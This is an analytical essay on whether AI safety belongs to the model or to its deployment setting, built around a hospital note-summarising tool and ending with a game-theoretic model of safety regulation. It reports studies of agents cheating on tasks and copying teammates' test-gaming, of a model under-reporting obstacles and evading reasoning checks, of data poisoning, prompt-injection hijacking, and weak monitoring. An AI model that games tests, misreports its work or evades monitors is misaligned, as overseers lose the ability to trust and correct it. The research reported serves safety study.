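Gray Swan has a commercial interest in AI safety, and it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's models did badly, so the partnership does not seem to have helped them. A bigger problem is that cheating rates depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models in hacking exercises. The institute, UK AISI, treats these figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have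 missed some cases.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much higher rates of cheating in *CheatBench* by making honest work difficult and planting a shortcut nearby. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, using only what the picture shows. Data attached to the image points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to open the file counts as cheating. Across ten kinds of task, the average cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

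Models' rankings vary less between tests than their failure rates do. Claude Opus 5.5 did well in both Gray Swan's test and CheatBench, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly in both. But an average can mislead a buyer, because a model's failure rate can differ widely between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of CheatBench's board games but in all of the benchmark's office tasks, where agents prepare documents for clients. The office-task rate is more relevant to a consultancy, since its staff do similar work.

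A newer model is not always safer, either. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than later models. The older models found fewer of the planted shortcuts and were less likely to use the ones they found. A customer who upgrades to get better work may therefore also get more cheating.

None of these tests measures the failure that matters most for the hospital's notes tool, which is leaving out an allergy. A test of remembered facts is only loosely relevant, because a summariser works from the original note. Artificial Analysis also lists a more relevant test, from a company called Wisedocs, that uses long, fragmented medical records. A good score on that test would still describe the model rather than the product the hospital buys.

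### What changes after the model leaves the developer

Customers cannot retrain a closed model from scratch, but a single sentence in its instructions may change its behaviour a lot. Phan and colleagues repeated their tests with one of two reminders at the end of each task: an instruction for the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, or just "Don't cheat!"

| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
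| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| To submit its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

Without a reminder to do their own work, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 look equally untrustworthy. With one, GPT-6 Astra almost stops cheating, while Claude Fable 5.1 still cheats in roughly one case in seven. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats slightly more with the reminder. Any customer can write such a reminder, but it helps a lot with some models and hardly at all with others, so a deployer's ability to correct the behaviour depends partly on the model.

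Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes manage the problem well. Mazeika added that models now follow instructions so literally that a badly worded one can have unwanted effects, and that smarter models may find new ways round the restrictions. Monitoring is therefore still necessary, and it can't rely only on what the model writes about its intentions. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

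The wording of the task matters as well. In one chess test, agents were originally told to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to call the opponents only "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to none. Each condition had only twenty games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be luck. Impossible targets seem to encourage cheating. A hospital that demands that summaries leave nothing out but stay within 100 words could be making a similar mistake.

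An application company may also change the harness, which is the software that gives a model its files, tools and ability to run commands. Phan and colleagues ran six models in both their developers' harnesses and a general-purpose one. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases in its developer's harness and 96.6% in the general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's average rate changed little, from 51.7% to 49.2%, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. A developer's test results may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a customer's software.

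Fine-tuning goes further than instructions or a harness because it changes the model's weights. A company building a medical, legal or financial product might train a model on old notes, contracts or loan files to get the right format and vocabulary. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which training on harmless, widely used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety. If this happened to the company's model, the company might see better summaries and have no reason to suspect that the model had become less safe.

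*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other subjects too. In a training set of 10,000 old notes, that would be 100 to 500 notes. Ordinary clerical mistakes may not have the same effect as that contamination, but a company can't assume that the good records will outweigh a few hundred bad ones.

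How much a change in behaviour from fine-tuning matters depends on the product. In a law firm's contract tool, it is a serious danger if the model becomes more likely to make things up, but only a small one if it becomes more willing to discuss explosives, because nobody there is asking about them. A fine-tuned product therefore needs tests for the faults that would hurt its own users. The developer's results can't replace those tests, because they describe the model before fine-tuning changed its weights.

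Companies can make a model less safe without changing its weights. Goh and colleagues cite other studies in which small changes to the standing instructions, or just to their length, made a model less safe. Adding retrieval, a search function that adds passages from relevant documents to the model's input, had the same effect. Most workplace AI products have both standing instructions and retrieval, including any notes tool that can look things up in a patient's records.

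Goh and colleagues at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, propose testing the whole application. An organisation first lists the risks that matter in its own work. A maker of aircraft parts worries about wrong technical answers and not much about hate speech, while a company that runs a companion chatbot might have the opposite priorities. The organisation then writes prompts meant to provoke each failure, sends them through the finished product, and measures the share of safe replies. The testers treat the product as a black box, so they see what a user would see, with the filters and instructions in place.

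Goh and colleagues tried this on two public-facing chatbots, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by adding known attack techniques to the basic set. The chatbots responded quite differently, which they attribute to the chatbots' different configurations and contexts. The tests revealed problems early enough for the teams to fix them before release. But the case study gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much the configuration mattered compared with the model.

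Goh and colleagues caution that a perfect score does not prove a product is safe, because nobody can try every prompt. They add that a product with a poor score may still be safe to use, because other measures may make attacks unlikely. For example, fewer users will try to abuse a product if they have to log in under their own names. They also warn that testing applications could shift the burden away from developers, and say that such testing should supplement developers' own tests.

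Their method would need changing for the notes tool because it is mostly designed to find bad replies to bad requests, and the tool could leave out an allergy when given an ordinary request. The application company would need real or realistic notes in which it already knew every allergy, and would count how many appeared in the summary. It could still use the black-box approach, since a fault in either the model or the software that shortens the notes would lower the count.

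Customers and developers can also put defences around a model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports a hijacking rate that excludes the company's extra protections. Meta offers a separate package of defences for open models, with one program that looks for hostile instructions and another that checks whether an agent is still doing what the user asked. In a public test, 17.6% of attacks succeeded with no defence, and the package reduced that share. A company that downloads an open model has to install such a package itself, and may not know that it should.

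### What appears only when agents work together

Most of these tests give one agent one task. But companies increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on each other's work, and a model can behave quite differently in a team than it does alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. If an agent could not finish the task, it was supposed to stop and explain why. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, so any agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

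When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

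The first agents to cheat did so without a bad example to follow. The team instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, which most managers would regard as a harmless description of the process. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

Catching the cheats had a limited effect. In one experiment an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 still cheated. Vaid suggests this is because an "accepted" label may work like permission, and even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that passes the test.

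Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When a team had one cheater and nothing carried an "accepted" label, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team first.

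Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended at least partly on the task.

The model mattered at least as much. Vaid repeated the main test with several other models, and the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, though, and cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general are immune.

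All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so agents in an insurance office may not copy shortcuts at the same 94% rate. But the experiments do show that a model that is mostly honest alone can be mostly dishonest in a team. Developers won't find this by testing single agents, nor will customers who try one agent before buying fifty.

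Suppose the hospital later uses a team of agents to write discharge letters, with a program that rejects any letter with an empty allergies box. One agent finds that "none known" always passes. If the other agents can read its accepted letters, they might start writing it too. The fault would lie partly in a model that takes shortcuts, partly in a check that tests whether the box is filled in but not whether the entry is correct, and partly in the decision to let the agents read each other's letters.

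### Abilities that customers add

The setting where a model is deployed can also make it more capable, which matters for frontier safety because a developer's tests may miss abilities that appear later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) divide these gains into three main kinds in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to reach its answers. This is a problem for safety policies that focus on the strongest closed models, because an attacker may get similar results from a weaker open one.

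Systems gain comes from tools and from software that organises the model's work. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, and in 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once people know the design of such a system, they can copy it cheaply, even though the model inside may have been very expensive to train.

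Asset gain comes from resources the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, unpublished information about pathogens or specialised equipment. Its size is hard to estimate because the owners keep these resources secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model's performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. Only a few organisations have such assets, so developers could work with national security agencies to test for asset gain.

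Goemans and colleagues also write that "the bulk of AI systems" built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. Ordinary tools and prompts, they say, are now so common that adding them doesn't change how dangerous the underlying model is. They doubt that it would be feasible or useful to make the companies behind language-learning apps or customer service agents follow frontier safety practices, beyond what existing law requires. They would ask more of a company whose coding assistant or general-purpose agent was much more capable than its base model, though they admit that such companies would be hard to identify.

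The notes tool clearly belongs with the majority, because it makes a model more useful to doctors without making it better at designing a pathogen. A research laboratory in the same hospital might not belong there if it connected a model to unpublished pathogen data and automated equipment. The hospital would be the deployer in both cases, so a law that sorted organisations only into developers and deployers would treat the two systems alike.

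One objection is that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve. Big Sleep and most other impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the model may remain the best place for controls. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still require the best model. This reply is good for cyberattacks, where software and computing power may be all an attacker needs, but weaker for biology, where somebody still has to grow the organism.

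Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if regulators scrutinised models less. But the authors want to keep controls on models and add others, including oversight of whole companies like Google DeepMind.

### Sorting the properties

The experiments allow a rough division of safety properties between the model and its setting.

| Property | Main source | In the hospital |
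| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to help with a weapon or a major cyberattack | The model, except where strong tools, extra computing or restricted assets add to it | The hospital can't find or remove this ability, and the notes tool does not increase it |
| Honest work, resistance to hostile text, admitting ignorance | Both | The application company chooses the model and has to test it again inside the product |
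| Complete summaries of long notes | Both | The developer can improve the model; the application company can add a check for allergies |
| Suitability for particular patients | Mostly the setting, though training data limits it | The hospital needs results for its own patients, including the oldest and sickest |
| The damage that one mistake can do | The setting | The hospital decides whether the tool may change records and whether doctors still see the full note |

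In the last row, the hospital has more power than the rest of the table might suggest. The hospital cannot make the model resist hostile text, but it can stop the tool from sending email or opening other patients' records. A hidden instruction in a referral letter could then spoil one summary and do little else. The spoiled summary could still cause harm if it left out an allergy and the doctor read nothing else, so limiting permissions protects better against data theft than against bad advice.

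Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI safety is not a model property holds up well for the cases they had in mind, since nothing in these experiments helps a model tell whether a polite email is part of a fraud. But the claim fails as a general rule. When two models cheat at rates of 0.8% and 62.8% on the same test, a customer's choice of model can matter more than almost anything the customer does afterwards.

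A safe model does not by itself make a product safe either. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated more than twice as much when run in different software, and gpt-5.6-luna went from mostly honest to mostly dishonest after seeing one cheat accepted. O'Keefe's position that safety is sometimes a property of the model fits the evidence best, although it leaves open when this is the case. For weapons knowledge, it nearly always is. For honesty, it seems that the model determines the range of possible behaviour and the setting determines where in that range the behaviour falls. The range was narrow for Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's tests and very wide for gpt-5.6-luna.

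When a property depends on both the model and the product, the most useful test is to run the actual model inside the actual product. The application company is the first organisation in the chain that can do this, because the developer doesn't have the product. The hospital often has neither the staff nor the access to do it.

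## What deployers are told and what developers learn back

To test the notes tool well, the application company has to know where the model is likely to fail. The developer may already know this from its own tests or from another customer's complaint. When a nurse adds an allergy that the tool left out, the hospital learns of a fault that the developer doesn't know about. Unless the organisations share this information, the next hospital will get the same fault, even if each of them acts carefully on what it knows.

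All three views of AI regulation depend on developers and deployers sharing information. Under use-based rules, hospitals and employers have to judge the tools they use. Under frontier rules, developers have to notice danger early, and some of the signs appear only when customers use their systems. EU law already requires developers to send documents to businesses further down the supply chain, but this helps little if the documents lack the information those businesses need.

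### What the documents answer

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is largely about frontier safety. OpenAI rates the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, and reports that the model is better than its predecessor at evading some checks on its reasoning.

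According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An agent that drafts forty discharge letters might therefore fail to mention that it couldn't open three of the records. An application company that reads the card can have its software count the records opened, instead of trusting the agent's report.

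Other results are harder to use. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that a claim that a model is safer than its predecessor is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Scores can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions or reorder the answer options. A high refusal rate can even be a bad sign. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test but would be unsuitable for a hospital's patient chatbot.

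The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models includes a model documentation form, and some of the form's fields are meant for companies that build on the model. Those fields cover the model's release date, licence, intended and forbidden uses, types of input and output, and the general nature of its training data. The developer must give this information to the company that builds an application, but not to the hospital that uses it, so the hospital has to ask its supplier. The form has no field for how often the model makes a particular mistake.

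| The hospital's question | What the documents offer | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the developer allow this use? | The form and the usage policy list intended and forbidden uses | Whether the model does the job well |
| Will the tool obey hostile text in a referral letter? | System cards often include tests of this | Whether the product's instructions and tools change the result |
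| How often does it leave out an allergy? | Usually nothing | The application company has to measure it |
| Does it do worse for very old patients? | A general description of the training data | The hospital has to check with its own notes |
| Has the model changed since the last test? | A change log, if the developer publishes one | Which version the product is running |

The gaps in the third and fourth rows are not entirely the developer's fault, because the same model can fail at different rates in different products. But a developer could publish how well its model retains details from documents of different lengths, so that the application company would know which notes to worry about. Ziosi and colleagues find that adoption of system cards is uneven, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

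### Scoring developers on disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measure of what developers disclose. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. The index scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

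The average final score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, which looks like a sharp fall in the last year. IBM got 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14.

The fall is partly due to harder criteria, however. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same as the year before, and 55 were completely new. The researchers tightened several others because companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as saying that a language model can generate text. They also scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Some of the rise in 2024 had come from a new method that let companies earn points for information they disclosed in their reports to the researchers. The averages therefore can't show how much more secretive developers became. Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs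 gave figures for the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, even though its total score was among the best.

| Part of the index | Average points | Share of available points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources used to build the model | 9.2 of 34 | 27% |
| The model and its release | 13.8 of 30 | 46% |
| Use of the model and its effects | 17.8 of 36 | 49% |

Developers did best on the part that covers use, which includes usage policies, contact points for people who find flaws, and data on what customers do with the model. But Wan and colleagues found that usage data and economic impact were among the topics companies disclosed least about. A deployer such as a hospital can usually find out what a developer forbids, but it will struggle to find out how many other hospitals use the model or what went wrong there.

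Companies that sell mainly to businesses were the most open. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, which suggests that disclosure needn't drive business customers away. Yet one company that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms with business customers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all came in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

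A customer that downloads a model's weights doesn't necessarily learn which tests the model failed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that releasing weights does not guarantee openness about risk assessment or downstream use, and that DeepSeek and Meta are quite opaque.

The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer earns the same point for publishing a bad result as for a good one. It covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. A hospital choosing a supplier in late 2026 will probably find the categories more useful than the scores, because they make a good list of information to ask for.

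### What the public version left out

Even a long public document can give the wrong impression. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers then read the company's internal version and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

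Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have agreed with METR about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake is serious because monitoring matters more as models become more able to do harm.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments did not change their conclusions. But they based the review only on the internal report, so Anthropic still chose what they saw.

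Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and a large amount of other internal data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

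This time Anthropic removed a lot from what METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research. METR's independence also has limits. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

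McCandlish's second reason is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but it hardly applies to the faults that affect a hospital. Learning that a model forgets allergies after thirty pages would not help anyone build a weapon or a stronger model. The commercial reason does apply, because a rival could quote the fault in its advertising. A developer unwilling to publish such results could still give them to customers in confidence, or let an outside tester examine the evidence and tell customers the conclusion. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a similar role to that tester, but the hospital would not receive their reports.

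### What the developer can see

Developers learn about misuse mainly by monitoring traffic. This works best when the text looks suspicious, as when a customer repeatedly asks for working attacks on a browser. It is less useful for catching a poor summary, which looks like any other summary. Suppose an application company's software cuts off long medical notes before sending them to the model, and a patient's allergy was on the last page. The developer's logs would show a short note and an accurate summary of it, so only someone with the original note could see the mistake.

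Privacy makes it harder for developers to learn about faults in their models. A hospital has good reason to require by contract that the developer delete patients' text immediately or never store it. This protects patients, but it also leaves the developer without evidence that would help it find a fault. Some developers now sort conversations into anonymous categories and publish the totals. These statistics can show that many people use a model to summarise medical notes, but they give little idea of how many summaries were wrong.

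When a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't see how the model is used. The developer may not even know that the company exists, so it can't warn the company directly when it finds a fault. It can only publish a notice and hope that people look for it.

Complete logs don't guarantee that a developer will notice a problem, either. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a group of records, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a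 first scan flagged, and the company found no further cases as serious.

Anthropic could freely read these records, which came from its own tests and training. It still took about seven months to find the January break-in, and did so partly because it had to show the records to an outsider. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar lapse, in which Anthropic didn't notice a gap in one of its safeguard classifiers for eleven months. It later had to revise an earlier assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A developer that can overlook a break-in in its own records is unlikely to notice a missing allergy at a hospital unless someone reports it.

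The hospital's report has to pass through the application company, which may well fix the problem without telling the developer. If it adds a second check for allergies, its own customers are safe, but the developer and the other companies whose products use the same model never hear about the fault.

Pooling reports would also reveal faults that no single hospital could recognise. Suppose the model omits an allergy in one of every 20,000 summaries. A hospital producing 500 summaries a day would have about nine omissions a year, and staff might blame each one on a badly written note. If a model update doubled the rate, the hospital could take months to notice. Two hundred such hospitals would together go from five omissions a day to ten, and anyone who received all their reports would probably see the change within a week or two.

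### Whether researchers study deployers' problems

Deployers could also learn from published research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability.

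The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention than before to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on health care, finance, false statements by models, and features that persuade or addict people. They recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI, because universities can't study data that only the companies can see.

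This supports the complaint that frontier research neglects deployers, but published papers are an imperfect measure of what companies study. A company may routinely study customers' problems and publish nothing, for privacy reasons or because the findings help it sell the product. Research done before a model's release can also help deployers. Better ways to make a model follow instructions should improve the notes tool even if the researchers never thought about hospitals.

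A 2026 dispute is about whether frontier researchers frame their questions in a way deployers can use. Researchers at Anthropic gave models the same problems many times and found that the models' mistakes became less consistent as the problems got harder. They concluded that future AI failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026) that this method needs problems with known answers, while organisations in regulated fields often use AI for open-ended work with no answer key.

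Kinne is right about much professional advice, but less so about the notes tool, because the original note shows whether a patient has an allergy. For that tool, the research helps the application company choose how to check for omissions. If omissions are random, the company can have the model summarise each note twice and compare the results. If the model always drops the same kind of detail, both summaries will probably omit it, so the company needs a different check.

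### What organisations check for themselves

Deployers that can't get information from developers can produce some of it with their own tests. The best figures on such testing come from American hospitals. In a 2025 Health Affairs paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey, which the federal government's health technology office funded. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for instance to estimate which patients were likely to get worse. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias.

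Hospitals with high profit margins, and those that belonged to a larger health system, were more likely to run such checks. A small independent hospital therefore depends more on its supplier's information and has less power to demand it. The figures may overstate how much checking hospitals do, because they are self-reported. They also come from a time when most hospital AI produced a score that staff could compare with what happened to the patient, which is quicker than checking a page of prose.

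Other organisations seem to do less. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed companies in July 2024 and published the results in 2025. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before using it, and a similar share said that employees reviewed a fifth or less. Larger organisations were more likely to manage privacy and security risks, but no more likely to address inaccurate output. Both surveys are old for this technology, and practice may have improved since.

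### What to put in a warning

A usable warning from a developer would be short. It would name the model version, describe the fault and the conditions that cause it, give a measured rate, and suggest a temporary workaround. For the notes tool, the developer might report that the model loses about one detail in 200 from documents of more than thirty pages, and that splitting the document reduces the loss. The application company could act on that the same day, but it would get much less from a 186-page risk report like Anthropic's, which was written for a different purpose.

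The hospital's report should be just as specific, giving the time, the product version and the harm done or avoided. The application company can add the model version and check whether the model received the whole note. The company can then write an invented note that causes the same mistake and send it to the developer, who can test it without any patient's record leaving the hospital.

Some warnings should stay private at first. Publishing a new jailbreak would help attackers before the developer could block it, but publishing the allergy fault would help nearly everyone. A single channel for both kinds of warning would be either too restricted to keep hospitals informed or too open to keep new jailbreaks from attackers.

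Someone also has to act on the warning. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organisations will respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes that these organisations exchange "if-then" plans in advance, including how they will decide that a signal is serious enough to act on. For example, the developer might promise to warn every customer within two days of confirming a fault that could injure patients. The application company could promise to switch back to the previous model version, and the hospital could promise to have doctors read the full notes until the company has switched.

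Such plans would need rehearsal, because something as simple as an out-of-date email address could make them fail. They would also create a record of who knew about a fault and when. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records protect careful companies in court and that secrecy leaves everyone worse off, but a company that has just found a serious fault in its own product may disagree.

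## How a duty on one company changes what another does

Suppose a law made the company that makes the notes tool responsible for catching missing allergies. The model's developer might then spend less on teaching the model to keep details from long documents, since the application company would have to repair any omissions. Economists call this free-riding. Fast Company Middle East compares it to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who could then relax their checks. If the developer cut back by more than the application company added, patients would be worse off than with no law.

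Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people will do, to work out when weak safety rules would backfire. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The result is a serious objection to weak rules on applications alone, although it probably applies to fewer real situations than the title suggests.

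### Two companies and one product

In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer moves first and raises it to β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². The application company then raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Because the costs are squared, an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. Safer products sell better, so the product earns rβ₁. The developer takes a share δ of that revenue and the application company keeps the rest:

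Developer's gain = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Application company's gain = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

A regulator can set a minimum level for the developer's model, θG, and another for the finished product, θD. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest case, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rules, the application company receives half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety in the product and spends the square of the safety it adds. It does best by adding 0.25, however safe the model already is. The developer can predict this and, by the same calculation, does best by building in 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

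Suppose the regulator requires a level of 0.49 in the finished product, just below the 0.5 the companies already reach, and nothing from the developer. The developer then knows that the product will reach 0.49 even if it builds nothing. Building nothing costs it nothing and brings in half of 0.49, or 0.245, which is better than 0.1875. The application company has to do all the work, which costs 0.49², or 0.2401, out of revenue of 0.245. It keeps 0.0049, which is slightly better than walking away.

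The rule reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.49. It also raises the developer's gain by almost a third and cuts the application company's by 97%, even though only the application company obeyed a rule.

A weaker minimum can do more damage. A developer that builds nothing earns half the minimum, θD. Once θD exceeds 0.375, that is more than the 0.1875 the developer earns by investing. With a minimum just above 0.375, safety drops to about that level, a quarter below the unregulated level. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer still earns more by investing. In this example, the rule therefore reduces safety whenever θD is between 0.375 and 0.5.

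If the minimum is above 0.5, the problem disappears for two reasons. Any product that meets the minimum is safer than the unregulated one, which was at 0.5. The developer also has to contribute again, because an application company that did all the work would lose money and drop out. If the minimum is 1, for example, the developer has to contribute about 0.29 to keep the application company from dropping out. Above 2, neither company can profit from the product, so there is no product.

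| Minimum levels | Developer builds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer gains | Application company gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Product 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Model 0.5 and product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

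The last row is the most encouraging, because safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. A voluntary agreement to do the same would not hold, because once the developer had built 0.5, the application company could break its promise, add only 0.25, and gain 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer expects this, so it never makes the investment. Laufer and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, and the pair of rules as a commitment device, because each company can invest knowing that the other must do so too. They think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

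The table also suggests a less flattering explanation. The developer gains 0.41 when the regulator sets a high standard for the product alone, but only 0.25 when the regulator achieves the same level of safety by putting duties on both companies. A developer that cared only about profit would prefer a law on its customers. This is a reason to check who funds arguments for use-based rules, though it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

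In the model, a rule on the developer alone makes the product safer. The application company keeps adding 0.25, because each extra unit of safety always earns it the same amount. If buyers valued each further improvement less than the last, the application company would cut back, but by less than the developer had added, so the product would still be safer.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with squared costs, some weak minimum on the product backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. The split does affect how much the rule can reduce safety. If the developer in the example received only a tenth of the revenue, the range of minimums that backfire would shrink to between 0.475 and 0.5, and safety could fall by 5% at most. Similarly, a developer whose fees are a small part of a medical product's price has little to gain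 from free-riding on that product.

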